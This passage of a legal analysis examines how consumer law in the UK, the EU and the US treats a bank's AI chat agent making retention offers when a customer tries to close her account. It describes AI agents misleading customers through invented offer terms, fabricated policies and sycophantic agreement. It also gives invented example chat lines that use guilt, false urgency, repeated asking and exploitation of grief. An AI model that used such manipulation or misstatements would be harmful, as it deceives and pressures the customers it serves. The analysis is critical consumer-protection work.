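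In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. They leave open whether it would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. For now, the proposal doesn't bind any bank. Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when the Commission published the text, and both can rewrite it.

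### The American tests of unfairness and abusiveness

US federal law has no rule about retention offers from banks, so the general ban on unfair, deceptive, or abusive practices governs them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law against most other businesses, applies the same test under its own statute.

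For Maya, the injury would be a $12 fee that she pays because she gave up on closing her account or thought she had closed it. Regulators treat a small loss to many people as substantial. If a bank receives 100,000 closure requests a year and 5% of those customers drop out and pay one more fee, together they lose $60,000. They lose another $60,000 for each further month they don't notice.

Whether customers can reasonably avoid the fee is a harder question. A bank would argue that they can, because refusing all three offers takes less than a minute. That is probably right for customers who understand that the account stays open until they do so. But customers who close the chat after the second offer, believing that "Please close my account" was enough, can't avoid a fee they don't expect.

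The bank can point to customers who save money by accepting an offer, but they could accept the same offer if the agent made it while processing the closure, so forcing them to respond adds little benefit. To show otherwise, the bank would need evidence that customers overlook good offers unless they have to answer them. It might have some, since people skip a lot of text, but that evidence would support one compulsory reply better than three.

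A practice can also be abusive, which doesn't require substantial injury. The statute gives two routes. A bank acts abusively if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of the product. It also does so if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect her own interests in selecting or using the product
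- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the bank to act in her interests

The bank's position is weakest if the agent answers Maya's request with an offer and doesn't tell her that the account will stay open until she replies. The bank then profits from her mistaken belief that the fee will stop. The argument that she can't protect herself is less certain, because although only the bank can close the account, she may be able to phone, visit a branch, or withdraw the money. If the agent tells her plainly that the account will stay open until she replies, a claim of abusiveness would be hard to sustain.

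The CFPB once gave more specific guidance in a January 2023 circular on subscriptions and similar arrangements, where it said companies could break the law by creating unreasonable barriers to cancellation. It withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with its circular on reopened accounts. Banks now have only the statute to go by, and no court appears to have applied it to an AI agent's retention offers.

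### Why detailed cancellation rules miss banks

American lawmakers have written much more precise rules for negative options, arrangements in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. A subscription that renews until the customer cancels is the usual example, and a bank account with a monthly fee works in much the same way.

The main federal statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). ROSCA requires online sellers to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent, and provide simple ways to stop recurring charges, according to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). The FTC is its main enforcer, but the FTC Act excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, and federal credit unions from the agency's authority.

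The FTC tried to go further with a "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024. It required a cancellation method "at least as easy to use" as the sign-up method, as Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026) explains. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The court didn't decide whether the requirements were reasonable.

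In March 2026 the FTC started again with a request for comments, an early stage that binds nobody. It reported that complaints about negative options had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. It asked whether it is unfair or deceptive to offer discounts, or "saves", instead of promptly honouring a cancellation request. It also asked how many customers accept such offers, how much they save, and how much longer cancelling takes for those who decline.

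These questions are also worth asking a bank, since the answers would largely determine the outcome of the unfairness test. In 2023 the FTC proposed a stricter approach that would have required sellers to ask customers whether they wanted to hear an offer, and to cancel immediately if they said no. The agency dropped that requirement from the 2024 rule.

About 30 states now have their own cancellation rules, according to Skadden's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). Since July 2025, California has required sellers who make a retention offer by phone to first tell customers that they can complete the cancellation at any time by saying they want to cancel. Online, sellers must show a "click to cancel" button beside the offer. These conditions would suit an AI agent well, but section 17605 of California's Business and Professions Code exempts banks, credit unions and other licensed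 financial institutions.

New York City's rule, in force since 1 October 2026, has the same gap because it exempts banks and their affiliates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) allows a retention offer after a request to cancel unless the offer obstructs or unreasonably delays the cancellation. A business that breaks the rule must repay whatever it charged after the customer's first attempt to cancel. If this remedy applied to banks, Maya would recover any fee that her bank took after her first message.

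These exemptions make some sense because banks have their own regulators, but those regulators have no equivalent rule. As a result, a Californian has more precise rights when cancelling a streaming service than when closing a bank account. A court or regulator could still use the subscription rules as evidence of what a reasonable process looks like.

Financial companies that aren't banks are less protected from FTC action. In March 2025 Cleo AI, whose app offers cash advances and budgeting help through a chatbot, agreed to pay $17 million to settle an FTC case. The agency alleged, among other things, that customers with an unpaid advance could not cancel their subscriptions. The case didn't depend on the use of a chatbot, but it shows that the FTC will apply subscription law to an app-based financial service.

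India's rules are broader. Its 2023 guidelines on dark patterns apply to platforms that systematically offer goods or services in the country, with no exemption for banks. They prohibit "subscription traps", which include making cancellation complex and lengthy. They also prohibit "nagging", which means making repeated and persistent requests for commercial gain without the user's specific permission. A bank there would be safer if its agent asked permission before making any offer.

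### The Amazon Prime settlement

The largest American case about obstructing cancellation concerns Prime, Amazon's paid membership. Customers could join with one or two clicks, but the FTC alleged in 2023 that cancelling took them through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, with offers and reminders of benefits along the way. Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Business Insider reported that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced it.

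Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement requires Amazon to provide a way to cancel that isn't difficult, costly or time-consuming and that uses the same method as signing up.

Maya's agent works in a similar way, since it answers a request to leave with a series of reasons to stay. But the comparison is limited, because the case also concerned people whom Amazon had allegedly enrolled without their consent, so the $2.5 billion settlement was not for a long cancellation process alone. Before the settlement, the judge had ruled against Amazon on some ROSCA violations, but these concerned when it disclosed its terms, and no court decided whether Iliad was lawful. ROSCA also has no practical equivalent for banks. The case is most useful as a warning about records. Amazon's internal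 documents became evidence of what the company knew about its process, and a bank's instructions to "make three offers first" could be used in the same way.

Amazon had already agreed with the European Commission in 2022 to let EU customers leave Prime in two clicks, after complaints from consumer organisations. The Commission relied on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. This was a negotiated commitment and set no precedent, but it suggests that European authorities see a long series of retention screens as a problem under that directive.

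### How common obstruction is

Obstructive cancellation is common online, though there is little evidence about banks. In early 2024 the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, a group of national authorities, examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. Nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern, and nearly 67% used more than one. The review is better evidence about signing up than about cancelling, because officials can test cancellation properly only after subscribing.

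Privacy authorities ran a parallel sweep of more than 1,000 websites and apps through the Global Privacy Enforcement Network. When users tried to delete their accounts, 35% of the sites and apps repeatedly asked them to reconsider. Another 9% demanded more personal information to delete an account than to open one. These accounts were mostly free, so the sites had less to lose when a user left than a bank that collects $144 a year from a customer.

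In *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2024), Sheil and colleagues went through the steps of subscribing and cancelling on popular news websites in four countries. They found deliberate barriers to cancelling on several sites. Some made readers phone a representative, and others made them type a set phrase before they could leave.

None of these studies concentrated on banks, which face closer supervision than most websites and so could behave better than these figures suggest. But banks have the same reasons to keep customers, and an AI agent makes repeated offers cheaper. It can make a third offer in a chat for a fraction of a cent, whereas a third offer by phone takes a minute of an employee's time and risks an argument.

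### One, two and three offers to Maya

To compare leaving with joining, suppose Maya opened her account through the same agent in five messages. She asked for the account, gave her details, passed an identity check, accepted the terms, and said where her first deposit would come from. Closing it takes three messages if the agent makes no offers. She asks, passes an identity check, and says where to send the $900. Each offer she has to answer separately adds one message, so leaving takes four messages with one offer, five with two, and six with three.

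By this count, closing an account takes as long as opening one if the bank makes two offers, and longer if it makes three. The count is a crude test because part of the effort of opening an account comes from legally required checks, and a bank shouldn't be allowed more offers because its application form is long. Comparing the closure with and without the offers is more informative. Three offers double the number of messages from three to six, and the bank doesn't need any of the extra replies to close the account.

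The agent can also make an offer without adding a message, by mentioning the bank's no-fee account in the same reply that asks where to send the $900. Maya can answer the question and ignore the offer. If the agent instead puts all three offers in one message and waits for an answer, she sends four messages, but she has more to read and may not see which reply will close the account.

The likely results below assume that the offers are true, that the agent uses no emotional pressure, and that it closes the account as soon as Maya answers the last offer. These results are inferences from general rules, because no regulator has published a limit on the number of offers.

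| What the agent does | Messages to leave | UK | EU | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions one offer while closing the account | 3 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Waits for an answer to one offer | 4 | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable |
| Waits for answers to two offers | 5 | Doubtful, unless the bank can show that the second helps customers | Probably not aggressive, but risky where national law bans repeated requests during closure | Probably lawful if the agent makes clear that the account is still open |
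| Waits for answers to three offers | 6 | Probably an unreasonable barrier | Probably not aggressive, but likely to break national law that bans repeated requests or harder exits during closure | Open to challenge as unfair if many customers drop out and keep paying |

The UK result is the firmest, because the FCA puts the burden on the bank to justify each step. The EU result depends heavily on the country and on how its courts read "when concluding". In the United States, much depends on what happens to customers who don't finish closing their accounts. A regulator would struggle to show substantial injury if nearly everyone refuses three offers and leaves within a minute, but would have a much better case if one customer in ten gives up after the second offer and pays for another two months.

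What Maya says can change these results. If she starts with "Please close my account, and I don't want any offers", she has refused the first offer before the agent makes it. Even one offer that delays the closure is then hard to justify in the UK, and it looks like a repeated request under the wording of Article 16e. The agent can't respect her refusal if the bank has built the three-offer rule into the closure tool.

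The outcome is also worse for the bank if Maya stops replying after the second offer. Her instruction to close the account still stands, but the agent may not know where to send the $900. It could stop the monthly fee and send her one message saying that the account will close as soon as she names a destination. If the bank instead leaves the account open and keeps charging her, the offers end up letting it collect fees from someone who asked to leave.

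## What a retention offer must disclose, and when it misleads

A misleading offer is unlawful in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union even if the agent makes it only once and closes the account as soon as the customer declines. A misleading statement gives a reasonable customer a false belief about something that matters to their decision, even if every word of it is true. A misleading omission leaves out information the customer needs to decide. Both often occur in the same chat message, because a short true statement can easily imply more than the bank means.

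### What Maya needs to know about an offer

Suppose the agent tells Maya, "We'll waive your monthly fee", but the bank's terms limit the waiver to three months. She would still pay $108 over the year, $36 less than without the waiver. But she had asked to close the account, which would have cost her nothing. If the agent added "you'll save $36", that would be true only for a customer who was going to stay anyway.

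To judge the offer, Maya needs to know:

- how long the benefit lasts
- what she has to do to get it or keep it, such as holding a minimum balance
- what she will pay afterwards
- what she loses by accepting, such as an older discount that the new one replaces
- whether accepting cancels her closure instruction

This list is an inference from general rules, and no law contains it in this exact form. EU law can also require a bank to disclose that it personalised a price. The agent can cover all five points in 42 words, so a bank would struggle to argue that a chat has no room for them: "I can waive your $12 monthly fee for three months, until 5 March. From then you'll pay $12 a month again. There are no conditions. If you accept, I'll cancel your closure request. If you don't, I'll carry on closing the account."

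### The American deception test

The Consumer Financial Protection Act bans deceptive practices but doesn't define them. The March 2022 version of the CFPB's *Unfair, Deceptive, or Abusive Acts or Practices*, a manual for bank examiners, sets out a test with three elements:

1. A representation, omission, act or practice misleads the consumer or is likely to.
2. The consumer's interpretation is reasonable under the circumstances.
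3. The misleading representation, omission, act or practice is material, which means that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

The manual is guidance, but the test comes from an older FTC policy statement and courts also apply it, so the test is more durable than much of the CFPB's other material. Berry (2026) reported in *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* that the agency had removed more than a decade of consumer guidance and public records from its website.

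"We'll waive your monthly fee" probably meets all three elements. Examiners look at the overall impression, and the sentence suggests that the fee is gone for good. "Waive" can also mean a temporary waiver, but this ambiguity does little to protect the bank, because a seller whose statement has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. It is enough for a "significant minority" of customers to misunderstand the sentence, although the manual gives no percentage. Information about costs is presumed to be material, and the bank doesn't have to intend to deceive.

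When and where the details appear also matters. Examiners assess a disclosure using the FTC's "four Ps": prominence, presentation, placement and proximity to the claim it qualifies. In a chat, the safest place for "for three months" is the sentence that contains the offer. A link to the full terms is weaker, and an email that arrives after Maya accepts may not help, since later truthful disclosures may not cure a deception. The manual's example is car-leasing advertisements that promised "$0 down" while unreadable small print disclosed costs of at least $1,000. The FTC argued that disclosing those costs when customers signed the lease was too late.

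### Misleading actions and omissions in the EU

Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading actions. A trader breaks it by giving false information about matters such as the price, a price advantage or the consumer's rights, or by presenting true information about them in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer. As with aggressive practices, the action must also be likely to change what the consumer decides.

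Article 7 covers misleading omissions. The trader must not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or provide it in an unclear, ambiguous or untimely way. Authorities take into account the medium's limits of space or time, but a chat has few. If Maya's bank were in Ireland, "We'll waive your monthly fee" would probably break both articles, because it creates a false impression of the price and omits the date when the fee returns.

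In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading commercial practice. The customer had asked UPC, a Hungarian cable company, when his billing period ended so that he could cancel on that date. UPC gave him the wrong date, and he ended up paying two providers for a few days. The court held that it didn't matter that the error was unintentional, that the cost was small, or that he could have found the right date himself. A bank might argue that one bad reply by an AI agent isn't a "practice", but the court rejected a similar argument in this case.

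This is probably the most useful European precedent for AI agents, because it rules out most of the excuses a bank would offer for an isolated error. An authority might still decide that one mistake doesn't deserve a fine. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar bans on misleading actions and omissions.

### Customer understanding in the UK

The Consumer Duty's binding rules on consumer understanding, in PRIN 2A.5, require a firm's communications to meet customers' information needs, be likely to make sense to them, and equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Communications must also be clear, fair and not misleading. An offer can therefore fall short of these rules because customers don't understand it, even if a court wouldn't call it deceptive.

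The Duty covers individual conversations as well as mass mailings. In its 2022 guidance, the FCA tells firms to pay appropriate regard to the needs and characteristics of the customer they are communicating with. If Maya replies to the offer with "great, so no more fees", the agent has clear evidence that she has misunderstood. It should correct her before recording her acceptance, even if its first message was complete. The guidance also suggests that firms ask whether their support communications are as clear as their sales communications.

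In September 2025 the FCA surveyed 38 firms, including retail banks, about how they check customers' understanding. *Consumer understanding* (2026) reports that several relied on sales data or a lack of complaints, which the FCA does not consider reliable evidence. A bank's save rate, the share of departing customers it persuades to stay, has the same flaw. If a customer stays because she thinks a three-month fee waiver is permanent, she counts as a success until she notices the charge in the fourth month.

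The review describes a better method, in which one firm tested its new product communications on a sample of vulnerable customers and redrafted them until the customers recalled at least 80% of the key points correctly. The firm also read live chat transcripts every week to find unclear wording. Maya's bank could ask customers who have just accepted the waiver what they will pay in the fourth month. The review creates no new requirements, but a bank now has little excuse for not knowing how customers read its offers. The review also cites a survey in which 34% of UK adults had poor or low financial numeracy, so a bank shouldn't expect every customer to work out the $108 themselves.

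### What the American product rules add

Regulation DD, the federal rule on deposit accounts, has more specific requirements for advertisements. Under the CFPB's *§ 1030.8 Advertising*, a bank may not call an account "free" if it may charge a maintenance or activity fee, and the official commentary treats "fees waived" the same way. A bank may advertise an account as free for a limited time if it states the period. "We'll waive your fee for three months" would probably satisfy this rule, even though it omits the fee that applies afterward.

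The CFPB's *§ 1030.2 Definitions* defines a bonus as something worth more than $10 in a year that a bank gives a customer for actions such as opening or maintaining an account. The definition excludes fee waivers of any value. If the agent offers Maya $25 to open a different account, it must disclose the annual percentage yield, any minimum balance, how long she has to wait or keep the account to earn the bonus, and when the bank will pay it. A $36 fee waiver doesn't require these disclosures. Neither does a $25 bonus for keeping her existing account, because messages about existing accounts are subject only to the general ban on misleading advertisements.

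Separate rules apply to rates on new accounts. Suppose the agent suggests a new savings account that pays 4% for six months and 1% after that. If it advertises a rate, it must state the annual percentage yield, about 2.5% here, along with both interest rates and how long each lasts. Maya would earn about $23 on her $900 in the first year. If the account also had a monthly fee, the agent would have to warn her that fees could reduce those earnings.

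It is uncertain whether a chat message is an "advertisement." The definition covers commercial messages in any medium. The commentary lists telephone solicitations as an example but excludes in-person discussions about the terms of a specific account. A bank could argue that a one-to-one chat is the modern equivalent of such a discussion. That argument is weak for Maya's bank, because an offer that the agent must make to every departing customer looks much more like a telephone solicitation.

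The CFPB's general disclosure rules require a bank to give the annual percentage yield when a customer asks aloud about the interest rates on its accounts. The advertising rules don't apply to that answer, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1030.3*. A chat agent probably can't rely on this exception, because a typed reply isn't "oral" in the ordinary sense. An agent that speaks by phone probably can, but only when it answers a question about rates, not when it volunteers an offer.

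Regulation Z is stricter about temporary prices on credit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.55 Limitations on increasing annual percentage rates, fees, and charges*, a card issuer may put a temporary fee or rate back up only if the lower price lasted at least six months, unless another exception applies. If the $12 were a monthly fee on Maya's credit card, the issuer would need another exception to restore it after a three-month waiver. The issuer must also disclose in writing, before the period starts, how long the lower price lasts and what the customer will pay afterwards. A related provision requires the issuer to put both facts close to the temporary price and make them equally prominent.

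Under that provision, the CFPB lets an issuer send the written terms after a customer accepts by telephone, if it explained them as part of the offer. The customer must then usually have 45 days to reject the deal, though not if the price simply returns to its old level. A chat agent doesn't need this procedure because it can show the written terms before the customer accepts. As with deposits, there is also a rule for spoken questions: the CFPB's *§ 1026.26 Use of annual percentage rate in oral disclosures* requires the issuer to state the annual percentage rate when someone asks aloud what a credit card costs. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.26* explains that this applies only if the issuer chooses to answer orally.

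The table compares these rules with what Maya needs to know. It assumes that the deposit offers count as advertisements.

| What the customer needs to know | Deposit fee waiver | Cash bonus for a new deposit account | Temporary card rate or fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Required | Time needed to earn the bonus | Required, at least six months |
| Conditions | Not specified | Minimum balance | Not specified |
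| Price afterwards | Not specified | Not specified | Required |
| What she loses by accepting | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Whether her closure instruction lapses | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

These rules were not written for customers who are trying to leave, which probably explains the gaps in the last two rows. The general deception test has to cover those gaps. In the EU, if accepting an offer means opening a different payment account, the Payment Accounts Directive requires the bank to give the customer a standard fee document in good time before they agree.

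### Warnings, deadlines and silence

An agent can also mislead customers about the consequences of leaving. A true warning is usually lawful, and the bank may have to give it. If Maya will lose $20 of cashback by closing before the end of the month, the agent should tell her the amount and the date before she decides, so that she can wait if she wants to. But "you'll be $20 worse off if you leave" is false, because closing the account also saves her $144 a year in fees.

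Warnings about credit scores are riskier. In the United States, the main credit bureaus generally don't include checking accounts in the reports behind people's scores, so closing one with $900 in it shouldn't lower Maya's score. If the agent tells her it will, the statement is false and plainly material. An unpaid overdraft is different, because the bank may pass the debt to a collector who reports it. In the UK, credit reference agencies do record current accounts, and closing an old one may have a small effect. An agent there could fairly say that closing the account "may slightly affect your credit score", but saying it "will damage your credit" would exaggerate.

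A language model could easily make the mistake of warning that closing a checking account will hurt a customer's credit score, because a lot of advice about credit scores concerns cards. Someone who owes $2,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000 is using 20% of the limit. If she closes a card with a $5,000 limit, she is using 40%, which can lower her score. This doesn't apply to a checking account, which has no such limit.

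"This offer ends when the chat ends" is misleading if Maya could get the same waiver by coming back tomorrow. The EU directive's blacklist bans false claims that terms are available only for a very limited time, when made to force an immediate decision and deprive consumers of time for an informed choice. A bank that put the sentence in the model's instructions would struggle to explain any other purpose. If the model invented the deadline without instruction, that purpose is harder to prove, but Article 6 still applies because it doesn't require intent. In the United States, a false deadline is presumptively material because it is an express claim about the offer.

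If the deadline is real, the statement isn't false, but it can still be unfair in the UK, where customers must be able to make properly informed decisions. Maya might reasonably want a day to compare accounts at other banks, and keeping a fee waiver open until then costs her bank almost nothing.

The hardest case is when the agent doesn't mention a cheaper account. Suppose the bank has a no-fee account that would suit Maya, but the agent mentions only the three-month waiver. American law doesn't generally require banks to tell customers about better products. But the CFPB's manual presumes that an omission is material if the bank knew or should have known that the customer needed the information to evaluate the product. Maya gave no reason for leaving, so the bank can argue that it didn't know she needed the information. That argument fails if she says, "The fee is too high." It also fails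 if the agent claims that the waiver is "the best I can do", because that claim is untrue.

Article 7 of the EU directive could lead to the same result, but it's less clear that information about a different product is "material" to a decision about this one. UK law protects Maya the most. The FCA tells firms in its guidance not to exploit customers' lack of knowledge, and offering a temporary fee waiver while hiding the no-fee account comes close to that. A UK bank should probably mention the no-fee account whenever price seems to be the reason a customer is leaving.

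### How language models get offers wrong

Misleading offers can come from the bank's instructions or from the model itself. If the instructions mention a fee waiver but not its length, the model may make up a plausible one, such as six months. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that common training and testing methods encourage this because they sometimes reward a guess but never reward "I don't know". On one test of factual questions, an older OpenAI model answered almost everything and was wrong 75% of the time. A newer one declined about half the questions and was wrong 26% of the time, although it gave slightly fewer correct answers. A bank's agent is much safer if it says it doesn't know an offer's terms than if it guesses them.

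In April 2025 the AI support agent of Cursor, a company that makes programming software, told users that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The policy did not exist, and some users cancelled before the company corrected the error. A bank's agent could invent a closing fee in the same way. Whether a bank must honour an offer that its agent invented is a separate question from whether the offer was misleading.

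Outdated information causes similar errors. A bank may end a promotion in March but leave the old description among the documents its agent searches. The agent then offers a waiver that the bank no longer provides, even though it has quoted a real document accurately. Better models don't fully solve this problem, because the document may not show that it is out of date. The 2026 test on an imaginary bank is only indirect evidence about such errors, because it measured completed tasks, not the accuracy of individual sentences.

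Models also tend to agree with customers, partly because people who rate answers during training often prefer agreement. In 2025 the UK consumer group Which? asked AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The real allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot didn't correct the figure. This was only one question put to public tools, but a bank's agent could make a similar mistake by answering "Yes, that's right!" if Maya asked, "So the fee is gone for good?"

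No bank appears to have published how often its agent misstates an offer. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) warned that language models had trouble telling correct information from incorrect, and that a wrong answer could break the law where accuracy is legally required. The report covered much weaker models than today's and stated that it was not a legal interpretation, but its legal point still applies. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, has urged Congress not to exempt AI from consumer-protection law.

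Under Regulation Z, a credit advertisement may mention specific terms only if the lender is actually prepared to offer them, according to the CFPB. An agent that makes up a lower card rate breaks this rule if its message counts as an advertisement. Whether it does is again uncertain, because the CFPB's *§ 1026.2 Definitions and rules of construction* covers messages that a lender announces "generally to prospective customers".

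Requiring an agent to make several offers makes errors more likely. If it states each offer correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about 3% of customers who hear three offers will receive at least one wrong statement, compared with 1% of those who hear one. Banks can reduce the risk by having ordinary software insert the amount, the end date and the price after the offer ends from the bank's current records, while the model handles the rest of the conversation. The model could still describe the offer wrongly when it answers a follow-up question, so the bank also has to check those replies.

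## Dark patterns and manipulation in conversation

An agent can state an offer accurately, make it only once, and still press a customer unfairly. Suppose it answers Maya's request with "You've been with us for six years. Are you really going to leave over $12?" If she has been a customer that long, the message is true, and she can dismiss it with one word. But it gives her no reason to stay and uses guilt to pressure her. Several laws restrict this kind of pressure, though lawmakers wrote them mostly with screens or salespeople in mind.

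### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and obstruction

In the broad sense, persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate two forms of it. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them weigh these for themselves. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. Coercion differs from both forms of persuasion because it forcibly restricts what a person can choose.

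Obstruction changes the task more than it changes the person's reasoning. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing classification that defines obstruction as dissuading someone from acting by making an interaction harder than it needs to be.

An agent that tells a customer "We have an account with no monthly fee" is using rational persuasion. Telling an American customer that closing a checking account will lower her credit score is deception, and making a customer respond to three offers before she can leave is obstruction. Asking her "Are you really going to leave over $12?" is an attempt at manipulation, because the question can only work by making her uncomfortable.

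A rough test, not found in any statute, helps separate warnings that count as appropriate friction from pressure. The test is whether a message still gives a reason once the emotion is removed. "Your rent goes out on Friday, and the payment will fail if I close the account today" may alarm the customer, but she needs to know it.

Definitions of dark patterns differ on whether anyone has to intend the effect. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines them as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes manipulative behaviour that emerges from a model's training without anyone planning it. The broader definition suits AI agents better, since it may be impossible to find anyone at the bank who wrote the sentence that pressed Maya. It also fits Article 16e of the EU's Consumer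 Rights Directive, which doesn't mention intent.

### How screen patterns become conversation

Dark patterns on a screen usually rely on layout, such as a bright button next to a faint link, but an agent has to achieve the same effect with words. The chat messages in this table are invented.

| Tactic | On a screen | In a chat with Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | A decline button labelled "No, I like paying full price" | "I worked hard to find you this deal, and you'd still rather go?" |
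| False urgency | A countdown that restarts when the page reloads | "I can hold this for two minutes, then it's gone." |
| Repeated asking | A pop-up that returns after the customer closes it | "Are you completely sure? Would half price change your mind?" |
| Feigned misunderstanding | A question with a double negative | "Got it, I'll close your savings goal. Your account stays open." |
| Changing the subject | A cancel link that leads to a page of benefits | "Sure. First, have you seen what you spent on groceries last month?" |
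| Appeal to a relationship | A picture of a sad mascot | "We've been through a lot together. I'd miss our chats." |

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the label on the decline button as an example of "confirm-shaming".

Feigned misunderstanding is the hardest of these to prove, because language models also misunderstand people by accident. The agent's error rates can provide evidence. If it treats 5% of refusals as acceptances but almost never treats an acceptance as a refusal, its mistakes favour the bank. The bank may not have intended this, but its position is much worse if it has seen the figures and left the agent unchanged than if it never knew.

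Changing the subject is a problem only if the new subject has nothing to do with closing the account. Asking Maya where to send her $900 also interrupts her, but the agent can't close the account without the answer.

Appeals to a relationship are much easier to make in a chat than on a web page. A page can show everyone "We'll miss you," but an agent can mention the mortgage it helped a customer with in March and respond to her reply. People also tend to feel they should answer a question, even when software asks it.

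### Whether dark-pattern law reaches conversation

Article 16e is the EU's most specific rule on dark patterns in financial services, and it regulates "online interfaces". The argument that it covers an agent's wording has four premises:

1. Traders must not design, organise or operate their online interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates consumers.
2. Article 16e takes its definition of an online interface from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. It covers any software, including websites and apps.
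3. An AI agent is software, and customers deal with the bank through it.
4. The agent works by producing words, so its wording is part of how the bank operates the interface.

If all four premises hold, a manipulative sentence can break the rule just as a manipulative button can. The first two come from the legislation, and the third is hard to dispute. The fourth is an inference that no court appears to have tested.

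A bank could object that the interface is the chat window and the messages are its content, since few lawyers would call an employee's messages in the same window part of the software. On the four-premise argument, an identical message could therefore break Article 16e if an AI agent wrote it but not if a person did. That looks odd, but it follows from the definition, which is based on software, and an employee isn't software. Accepting the objection would also leave the rule with very little effect in chat. For example, one of the practices it lists is asking people again for a choice they have already made, which a chat agent can only do in words.

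Spoken calls are harder to classify. The definition doesn't require a screen, so an agent that talks to customers inside the bank's app probably qualifies. If Maya phones the bank on an ordinary line, a court could reasonably decide either way, because software still produces the speech but she isn't using anything online in the everyday sense.

The bank might also argue that nobody designed the sentence, since the model wrote it for one customer and may never write it again. This defence is stronger for a single strange reply than for a policy, because an instruction to make three offers creates the same pattern in every chat, even if the wording varies. The rule also covers operating an interface as well as designing one, which arguably includes choosing a model, instructing it and deciding whether to check what it writes.

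Even if the argument succeeds, Article 16e applies only "when concluding" contracts, so it may not cover an agent that is just talking a customer out of closing an account.

### Aggressive practices and undue influence

Article 8 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive avoids most of these problems. It covers commercial practices in any medium, so it applies whether the pressure comes from a person or a program, in speech or in text.

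The most relevant kind of pressure is undue influence. The directive defines this as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Maya's bank arguably has such a position, because it holds her money and only it can close the account. It is harder to show that a few sentences in a chat limited her ability to decide.

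In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Orange Polska, a Polish phone company whose couriers brought contracts to customers and waited while they decided whether to sign. The court held that this practice was not automatically aggressive, but that a courier's behaviour could make it so. Its examples included telling customers that any delay would mean worse terms, or that the courier might get a bad assessment from his employer if they didn't sign.

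Both examples have obvious equivalents in a chat. An agent could say "This rate disappears if you leave the conversation" for the first and "If you close your account, it counts against me" for the second. The second statement might even be true if the bank scores the agent on its save rate. The ruling makes it hard for a bank to argue that words alone can never be aggressive.

Article 9 lists what a court should consider. Besides the barriers to leaving in Article 9(d), the list includes the timing, nature and persistence of the pressure, threatening or abusive language, and threats of action that the trader can't legally take. Another factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

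That last factor could be important for AI agents, because customers often explain why they are leaving. Suppose Maya writes that she is closing the account because her husband has died. If the agent answers, "He'd want you to keep your finances stable," it uses her grief to keep her as a customer. The bank would struggle to claim it didn't know about the death, because her message is in its records.

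A single remark about a customer leaving over $12 would probably not break Article 8, because the average consumer would ignore it. Using a customer's bereavement to retain her probably would break it if this was likely to change her decision. Using guilt and false urgency that increase each time she refuses might also break it.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has a similar ban on aggressive practices. The Consumer Duty may be easier to apply, because it requires firms to act in good faith. The FCA's guidance on the good-faith requirement warns against exploiting customers' emotions or behavioural biases to mislead them or create demand for a product. A US regulator would have to use the general tests of unfairness and abusiveness.

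### Why the AI Act would seldom apply

The EU's AI Act contains a ban on manipulation that sounds as though it was written for this situation. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited an AI system if all of these conditions are met:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
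- It thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

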